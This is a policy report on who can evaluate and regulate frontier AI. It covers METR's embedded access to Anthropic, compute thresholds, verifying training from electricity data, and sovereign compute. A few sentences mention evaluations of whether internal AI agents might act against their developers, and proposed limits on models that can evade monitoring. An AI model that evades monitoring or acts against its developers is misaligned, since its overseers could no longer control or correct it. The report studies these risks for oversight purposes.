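Local clusters have advantages for testing open-weight models, especially with medical or government data that can't leave the country. They don't help an evaluator test a closed model, because only the developer and its partners can run it. A grant for tokens would help that evaluator more than a grant for GPUs. A fund of $1 million would cover 1,250 median agent evaluations on HAL, or about 105 rounds of PaperBench.

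Sharing results could reduce costs further. Companies, universities and auditors often each pay to run the same model on the same benchmark, then publish little more than a score. If they released full records of what the agents did, as the Hugging Face article recommends, a researcher with only a laptop could look for errors the first team missed.

### Kenya and the international testing network

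Testing bodies from ten governments formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (2026) listed the network's members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

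Kenya is the only African member and the only one that isn't a high-income economy. China, India and the UAE, which have far more AI computing than Kenya, aren't members. Politics and expertise therefore seem to matter more for membership than local computing does.

The network has run three joint tests:

| Date | Test | Leaders | Kenya took part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October–November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B on mathematics, reading and multilingual questions | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | No |
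| Published February 2025 | How well models follow safety rules in different languages | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Yes |
| Published July 2025 | Agents' handling of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity | United Kingdom, Singapore, Japan | Yes |

The first test was partly for practice. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the three teams met weekly and recorded choices that can change a score, such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers. Llama's weights were public, so the teams could run the model without special access from Meta.

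Two 2025 summaries from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* and *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, list Kenya as a participant in the later tests. They don't specify how much work each country did or whose chips it used, but they are still good evidence that a country can join international model testing while its grid is short of power in the evening. Kenya can also contribute knowledge that computing doesn't provide, such as the Swahili needed to recognize a dangerous answer that an English-speaking team with thousands of GPUs may miss.

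### METR's access to Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models, has plenty of electricity and money. In an August 2026 update, it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. It also has unusually close access to Anthropic, which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes as "employee-like". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace and company equipment.

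METR used its access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its staff did the work of about two and a half full-time employees between 12 August and 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens. The team didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026).

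METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or three times the earlier rate. The evidence that readers can see includes scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, these scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

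According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

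Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove details that could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern, because published training methods could speed up competitors with weaker safeguards. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in secrecy, and outsiders can't judge whether it removed more than safety required. METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

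The access still allowed METR to correct the public record. In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in a private version of the document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but also thought that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An outsider with only the public version could not have compared the two versions, even with unlimited computing.

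Redactions aren't always so extensive. In an earlier exercise, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models so it could examine whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. The later assessment needed data on how quickly Anthropic was improving its models, which would be much more useful to a competitor.

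Developers also control how much time evaluators get. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. More computing power lets them run more attempts at once, but people still need time to read the results and design new tests.

Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluators who work inside AI companies. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there are no standards yet for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. For now, the developer chooses which evaluators to admit. Anthropic has named METR, Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio as evaluators and is talking to Hugging Face. None of the four has its headquarters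 in a developing country.

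## Legal analysis of which states can regulate frontier AI

Evaluators such as METR see only what a developer agrees to show them. A government can demand more if it has legal power over the developer, or over the chips, data centres or customers that the developer depends on. Some researchers think countries that host AI data centres will find it much easier to make such demands. Because data centres need a lot of electricity, this would make electricity an indirect source of regulatory power.

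### The argument for compute governance

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for compute governance. Developers need data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, so they are hard to control, but chips are physical objects. Large training clusters are detectable because they fill big buildings and draw a lot of power. Chips are also excludable, since a manufacturer can refuse to deliver them and a cloud company can close an account. Regulators can count the chips and the hours they run, and a handful of companies control the main steps in making chips.

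Sastry and colleagues describe how governments could use these properties to keep an international register of chips, build chips that can't start a risky run until several parties approve it, or require companies to report large training runs. The researchers disagree among themselves about which of these measures are desirable. They warn that compute governance could threaten privacy, expose trade secrets and concentrate power, and they recommend leaving small-scale computing alone.

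Regulators could also work through cloud companies. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) compares these companies to banks, which have to identify their customers, keep records and block illegal payments. A cloud company could probably use the billing records and basic data on hardware use it already has to distinguish a large training run from inference and estimate how many operations the run took. It can't currently check what data the customer trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test without access to the customer's code and data.

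The United States began to set up such a system in 2023 with Executive Order 14110, which would have required cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Heim and colleagues also want the rules to cover developers that own their data centres, so that developers can't avoid the rules by using their own computing power. But these developers would be reporting on themselves, so the regulator would lose the independent source of information that makes the idea attractive.

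### From hosting to regulatory power

In the paper presenting their 2023 census of cloud regions, Lehdonvirta and colleagues add that a state can use its own officials to enforce the law at data centres on its territory. A country with training chips could require an audit of a developer's algorithms and data before a training run starts. A country with only inference chips could decide which models run on them. A country with neither would depend on systems that other states regulate. They therefore suggest that data centres and electricity networks may prove essential for a state that wants to regulate independently.

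The argument has three steps: electricity attracts data centres, a data centre gives the host state legal control over what happens inside it, and that control gives the state influence over the developer. The connection between electricity and data centres is real but weak. A very large site needs spare firm capacity, but the stalled campus at Olkaria suggests that customers and money can matter more.

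A state that hosts data centres has legal authority over them, but using it is harder in practice. The state can withdraw a permit or send inspectors, but the inspectors may find only machines running encrypted work for customers they can't identify. The useful records are often at the cloud company's headquarters in another country. This may be why Heim and colleagues would regulate the company that owns the data centres rather than each building. A host state that wants to know what its data centres are doing needs a disclosure law and engineers who can check what companies report.

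The host country's influence over the developer is the most doubtful link. Training runs don't have to respond to users immediately, so a developer that dislikes one country's conditions can train in another. Heim and colleagues accept that their scheme needs support from many countries to keep developers from moving to places with weaker oversight. The host also has to act before the run ends, because the trained model can be sent abroad quickly. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter is a terabyte, which takes about 13 minutes to send over a connection of 10 gigabits per second.

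Moving a training run is harder when chips and power are scarce, as they are now. In the Carnegie model, a year's delay costs the owner of a 100 MW site $543 million, so a developer might accept extensive inspection to avoid a delay. A host country's influence therefore depends on how quickly the developer could find equivalent capacity elsewhere, and it will shrink if other countries build more than developers need.

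American states provide a rough test of whether governing frontier AI depends on access to electricity. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, examines California, New York and Illinois, the three states that have passed laws on frontier AI. The biggest data centre campuses described so far are in Indiana, Tennessee, Texas and Wisconsin. Political differences between the states could explain much of this pattern, but a state evidently doesn't need to host the largest data centres to regulate the companies that use them. California can regulate Anthropic, which is headquartered in San Francisco, although the company's largest known site is in Indiana.

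### Five routes to influence

Hosting is one of at least five ways for a state to influence a frontier developer.

| Route | Main holders | What they can do | Role of electricity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hosting the data centre | The United States, China and a few others | Inspect a site, set conditions or close it | Large, though other factors also decide who hosts |
| Jurisdiction over the developer | The United States and China | Require safety plans, reports and audits | Almost none |
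| Control of a large market | The European Union, the United States and China | Fine a company or ban its model | Small |
| Control of chip exports | The United States, with the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan | Refuse chips or attach conditions | Almost none |
| Home law of the cloud provider | The United States and China | Demand data or restrict customers abroad | Almost none |

A state can regulate frontier AI most directly when it has jurisdiction over the developer. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage serious risks and to report dangerous incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as letting companies design their own safety practices while government bodies check their claims. New York's RAISE Act is similar, and from January 2027 it requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72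 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The public won't see these reports, because the law exempts them from the state's freedom of information rules.

Legal authority over a company doesn't guarantee much pressure on it. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Epoch AI's Josh You calculates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is about $4.5 million an hour, so the larger fine equals about 40 minutes of spending. Damage to its reputation would probably worry a company more than the fine.

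The United States also has no national equivalent. As of 4 November 2026, Congress had passed no law setting general rules for private AI systems, according to 張 (2026), in *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*. The United States has the strongest legal position of any country to regulate frontier AI but leaves much of it unused. China makes more use of its position, requiring companies to register public chatbots and submit them to a security assessment before launch.

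The European Union regulates frontier AI through access to its market. Its AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company trained it. The European Commission can request documents, test a model, order its withdrawal and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The EU has only a small share of the world's AI computing, which makes it the clearest counterexample to the idea that regulatory power depends on having data centres.

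A state can use its market power to regulate AI companies only if they would rather comply than leave. Meta withheld some of its Llama models from the EU in 2024 because it considered the rules too unpredictable, and small markets are much easier to abandon. Sub-Saharan Africa's economy is less than a tenth the size of Europe and Central Asia's, so even a united African market would have far less leverage. Poor electricity access contributes modestly to this weakness, because people without reliable power and internet access aren't valuable customers.

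Export controls give influence to countries that make chips or the machines for producing them. The United States used export controls to set conditions for the UAE's campus. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which in 2024 was the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so the Dutch government can help decide who gets these machines. It has this influence even though new data centres in the Netherlands wait up to ten years for a grid connection. A government can use export controls to refuse a shipment or demand security measures, but it has little say over how developers use chips they already own.

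The laws of a cloud provider's home country can also apply to its sites in a host country. Lehdonvirta and colleagues consider this important, but their census did not cover it. Under the American CLOUD Act of 2018, law enforcement agencies can demand data from American companies wherever they store it, and China's National Intelligence Law may have a similar reach. American companies ran about two-thirds of the AI cloud regions in the 2025 count, most of them abroad. The host countries share authority over those sites with the US government. If the two governments give contradictory orders, the company has to decide which to disobey, and it will probably fear its home government more.

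### What a host can bargain for

A foreign-owned site can involve several governments. At Stargate UAE, the land and power are Emirati, the chips are American, and the likely user is OpenAI, an American developer whose most important research staff are elsewhere. The UAE can inspect the buildings or shut off the power, but it can't tell OpenAI how to train or test its models unless the contract or Emirati law allows it.

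Cutting off a site's electricity would be a strong threat, because a new 100 MW site earns nearly $200 million a month, while the utility would lose only about $5.5 million a month in sales at American prices. But a government could hardly use the threat twice, because other investors would demand higher returns or stay away, and the company might claim compensation under an investment treaty.

In mining and oil, the investor usually has the stronger bargaining position until it builds, and the host state has it afterwards, because the investor can't move a mine. Economists call this an obsolescing bargain. It applies only partly to data centres, because most of the cost of a site is computer equipment, which the owner could remove. The owner also replaces its chips every four years or so, and could install the new ones elsewhere. The host state would do better to write its demands into the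 first agreement than to rely on pressure later.

Governments already attach conditions to data centres when they issue permits and grid connections. Ireland requires large new sites to provide generation or storage, and Johor rejects some of those that would use too much water or power. These conditions concern resources, but a country could use the same procedures to ask about AI. Tamsi, the hypothetical country with 500 MW of spare hydroelectric power, could ask the company to:

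- report any training run above an agreed size before it begins;
- send the regulator hourly power readings for each building;
- keep usage records that an approved auditor can inspect;
- reserve 3% of the computing capacity for public bodies and universities.

The first three would cost the company little money, though it might object to losing secrecy. The fourth would cost about as much as the company could afford in return for opening a year earlier, if finance cost the same in Tamsi as in Texas. Reserved capacity would let Tamsi's own researchers test open-weight models, but it wouldn't give them access to the weights of a closed model that the company trains nearby.

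A neighbouring country with a similar electricity supply could undercut Tamsi by setting no conditions. Countries in the same region could prevent this by agreeing on minimum conditions, as some do for mining taxes. But the country with the least to offer otherwise has the most to gain from breaking the agreement.

### Compute thresholds

Regulators need a rule for which models to cover, and they usually set a threshold on the number of operations used in training. The table lists three laws that do this.

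| Law | Threshold | Revenue test | In force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | None | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Heavier duties above $500 million a year | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Heavier duties above $500 million a year | January 2027 |

In July 2026, Illinois passed its own law that will require yearly audits of the largest companies, according to PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives the law's starting date as 2027.

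Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide to SB 53, explains that a model's compute total includes the first training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. This closes a loophole, because a developer could otherwise train a modest base model and do most of the training afterwards.

The next table gives rough estimates of the power needed to finish a training run at each of these thresholds in 100 days, first with H100s at 1,700 watts each and then with chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2. An H100 does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during a large run, judging by the training of Llama 3.1 405B.

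| Operations in the run | H100-equivalents | Power with H100s | Power with newer chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 5 MW | 3 MW |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 49 MW | 30 MW |
| 10^27 | 290,000 | 490 MW | 300 MW |

A training run at the EU's compute threshold takes no more power than Cassava's planned cluster in South Africa. Even a run of 10^26 operations needs only a medium-sized data centre. Gigawatt campuses are many times larger than a developer needs to come under legal scrutiny.

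Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026). That puts them below California's threshold. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic has confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so it is close to the total that California counts.

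Kaplan's statement covers most of the models, but the strongest may be exceptions. A reply to backslashN points out that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models could have used more without contradicting it. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, puts leading models at about 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Both claims can be true if a few flagship models are far larger than the rest. But Kaplan's figure suggests that not every model near the frontier needs a run of several hundred megawatts, the size that EPRI and Epoch AI's growth rates imply for late 2026.

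A fixed compute threshold misses more and more models with a given level of capability, mainly because algorithms improve. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, matching a model that took 10^26 operations to train takes about 1.7 × 10^25 operations a year later, and falls below the EU's threshold of 10^25 after roughly 15 months. At the older estimate of a threefold yearly gain, this takes just over two years.

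Earlier forecasts raised the opposite worry, that too many models would cross the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028, and Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to cope with many qualifying models or keep raising the threshold. Both problems can occur together. As chips become cheaper, more developers will cross a fixed threshold with models well behind the frontier, while an efficient developer may stay under it with a much better model. Raising the threshold would exempt more of the weaker models, but also more of the capable ones.

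Anthropic wants to lower the training compute threshold for regulation, and since June has recommended 10^25 FLOPs for large developers' models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said a threshold of 10^26 alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face outside regulation. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

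Sacks objects that a cutoff of 10^25 FLOP would burden smaller developers and help richer ones. A revenue test like the one in California and New York would address much of this objection, but it would be less effective for a small, efficient company that trains a dangerous model before earning much revenue.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using a compute threshold only as a first filter that triggers notification and closer study, such as model evaluations, and says that regulators should update it and add other measures. Kaplan's disclosure fits that advice well. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic now proposes limits based on what finished models can do, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new models AI does. All of these limits require access to the models, so they would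 shift the regulator's attention from data centres to developers.

### Checking large sites with electricity data

A regulator that depends on companies' own reports needs some way to check them. Electricity readings can set an upper limit on how much training a site could have done:

Maximum operations = IT power × H100-equivalents per MW × operations per second × running time

A site that draws 100 MW for 100 days with a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.25 has 80 MW of IT power. With chips like those at Colossus 2, it would have about 94,000 H100-equivalents and could perform up to 3.3 × 10^26 operations in that time, compared with 1.3 × 10^26 with Huawei chips like those at Horinger. A regulator that doesn't know which chips the site uses could therefore misestimate this limit by a factor of two and a half.

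The calculation is most useful for ruling out possibilities. A site that draws 1 MW can't reach even 10^25 operations in 100 days, so a regulator can ignore most office buildings and small computer rooms. A company would also find it hard to explain why a data centre it describes as half empty uses as much power as a full one.

Power readings are poor evidence of how a company is using its chips. A training run usually draws steady power for weeks, whereas power use for inference often follows users' working day, but a company can run both in the same building and fill quiet hours with other jobs. Most of the world's AI chips probably aren't used for frontier work, since Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together use under half of the world's AI compute. A developer could also split a training run between several ordinary-looking sites, or use on-site gas turbines that don't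 appear in the grid operator's data.

Registers can supply some of the missing information. Lehdonvirta and colleagues report that Norway requires data centre operators to register with the government and give basic details of their capacity and workloads. Their 2023 census found no cloud regions with GPUs in Norway, so the country introduced this rule without being an important host. The EU's energy efficiency rules similarly require data centres with at least 500 kW of IT power to report their electricity use each year. That threshold is enough power for about 390 H100s, far fewer than a frontier run needs. A regulator could not detect a false entry from either register alone, but could compare the entries with electricity bills and customs records.

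Satellite images are valuable for checking other countries because they don't require the host's cooperation. But the uncertainty for a single site can be large. At Horinger, the top of the estimated range is almost four times the bottom. Satellite images also can't distinguish a training run from a chatbot service, and a 5 MW cluster inside an old warehouse may not be recognizable.

Auditors need the companies' own records to learn what the chips are being used for. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job with its chip-hours, purpose, user, model and data, so that auditors can verify promises to devote less compute to making models more capable. They concede that the basic method isn't robust enough against a company that wants to cheat, but argue that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%. Electricity readings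 would help auditors check the logs. If the logged jobs account for 50,000 chips but the site draws enough power for 80,000, the auditor knows that something is missing from the log.

Kaplan's figure makes small runs a more serious concern. At $2.50 per H100-hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $170 million, less than 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in one quarter. backslashN calls this bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters, since a secret project might need far less computing than their designers assumed. According to the reply on LessWrong, the most dangerous capabilities may still need more than 10^26 operations. Either way, a gigawatt campus will be much easier to detect from electricity data than a training run that reproduces last year's best model.

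### Definitions of sovereign compute

Governments often present a domestic data centre as a way to gain control over AI, but they mean different things by control. Syed and colleagues distinguish sovereign AI from narrower ideas such as data sovereignty, which is legal authority over personal and government data, and cloud sovereignty, which concerns where a service runs and who can access it. Sovereign AI also includes the ability to adapt models and set safety rules, and it can range from full domestic control to managed dependence on foreign suppliers.

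The answer for a particular site depends on whether the definition uses location, ownership or chip supply:

| Site | Location | Owner | AI chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stargate UAE | UAE | Probably G42, an Emirati company | American |
| Microsoft's cloud regions in South Africa | South Africa | American | Mostly American |
| Planned EU gigafactories | European Union | European-led consortia | Mostly American at first |
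| Huawei's campus at Horinger | China | Chinese | Chinese, probably with some foreign memory |

Every site in the table counts as sovereign if the test is location. If the test is ownership, Microsoft's cloud regions do not count, and under a strict test of chip supply, no site counts except perhaps Horinger. Stricter tests also reduce the number of countries that count as sovereign. Few of the 33 countries with AI cloud regions in the 2025 Oxford count had any run by a domestic company, and even the United States depends on Taiwan's chip factories.

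*Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that a definition based on where data is located can overstate a country's control, which also depends on ownership and supply chains. This is a fair criticism of many national announcements, but location still matters for some purposes. A hospital may need to keep patient records in the country, and a court can seize a server in its own jurisdiction even if a foreign company owns it.

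*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) offers a more practical definition, under which a country is sovereign if it can design, operate and control AI systems within local limits on power, cooling and networks, without relying too heavily on outsiders. None of the other definitions makes electricity central. On this view, a country that owns its chips but needs imported fuel to run them still depends on outsiders. But "too heavily" is a matter of judgement, so a government could still call almost any project sovereign.

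None of these definitions covers regulatory power. Microsoft must obey South African law in Johannesburg regardless of who made its chips, and the EU can fine a company that has no European data centre. A government that mainly wants to regulate AI may get more for its money by hiring lawyers and engineers than by building a sovereign cluster. New York has chosen a middle course, with a new research centre that will assess developers' safety plans using over 80 researchers and access to an existing public cluster.

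### What UN and regional schemes offer

For countries with no large market, developer or data centre, the United Nations mainly offers a voice and access to information. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue was due to hold its first meeting in Geneva in July 2026. The panel is meant to summarise evidence on AI's risks and benefits, and no more than two of its members can come from the same country. It could save a small government from doing its own research, but it can't compel a company to disclose anything.

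In February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres also called for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries build basic AI capacity. That would pay for one AI data centre of about 100 MW at Epoch AI's estimated price. The money would go much further if governments spent it on training, staff and access to existing models. At $800 each, 1% of the fund would pay for 37,500 median agent evaluations on HAL. UNDP already takes this approach on a small scale through cloud credits and shared GPU sites.

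At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments supported a proposed $60 billion AI fund. That much money could buy about 2 GW of AI computing, more than the forecast capacity of all Africa's data centres in 2030. But the $60 billion is a target that depends heavily on private investors, who are likely to want the same guarantees that Microsoft reportedly asked Kenya for.

The European Union has gone furthest in sharing both computing and authority. A member state without a gigafactory can buy time on one elsewhere, and the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models on behalf of all 27 members. Malta, with about half a million people and no prospect of a frontier data centre, therefore benefits from rules that developers must follow or risk losing a market of 450 million people. The African Union has no comparable power to fine a developer or withdraw its model. Its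 members could create that power without any spare electricity capacity, but they would have to agree on a common law and give a shared body the authority to enforce it.
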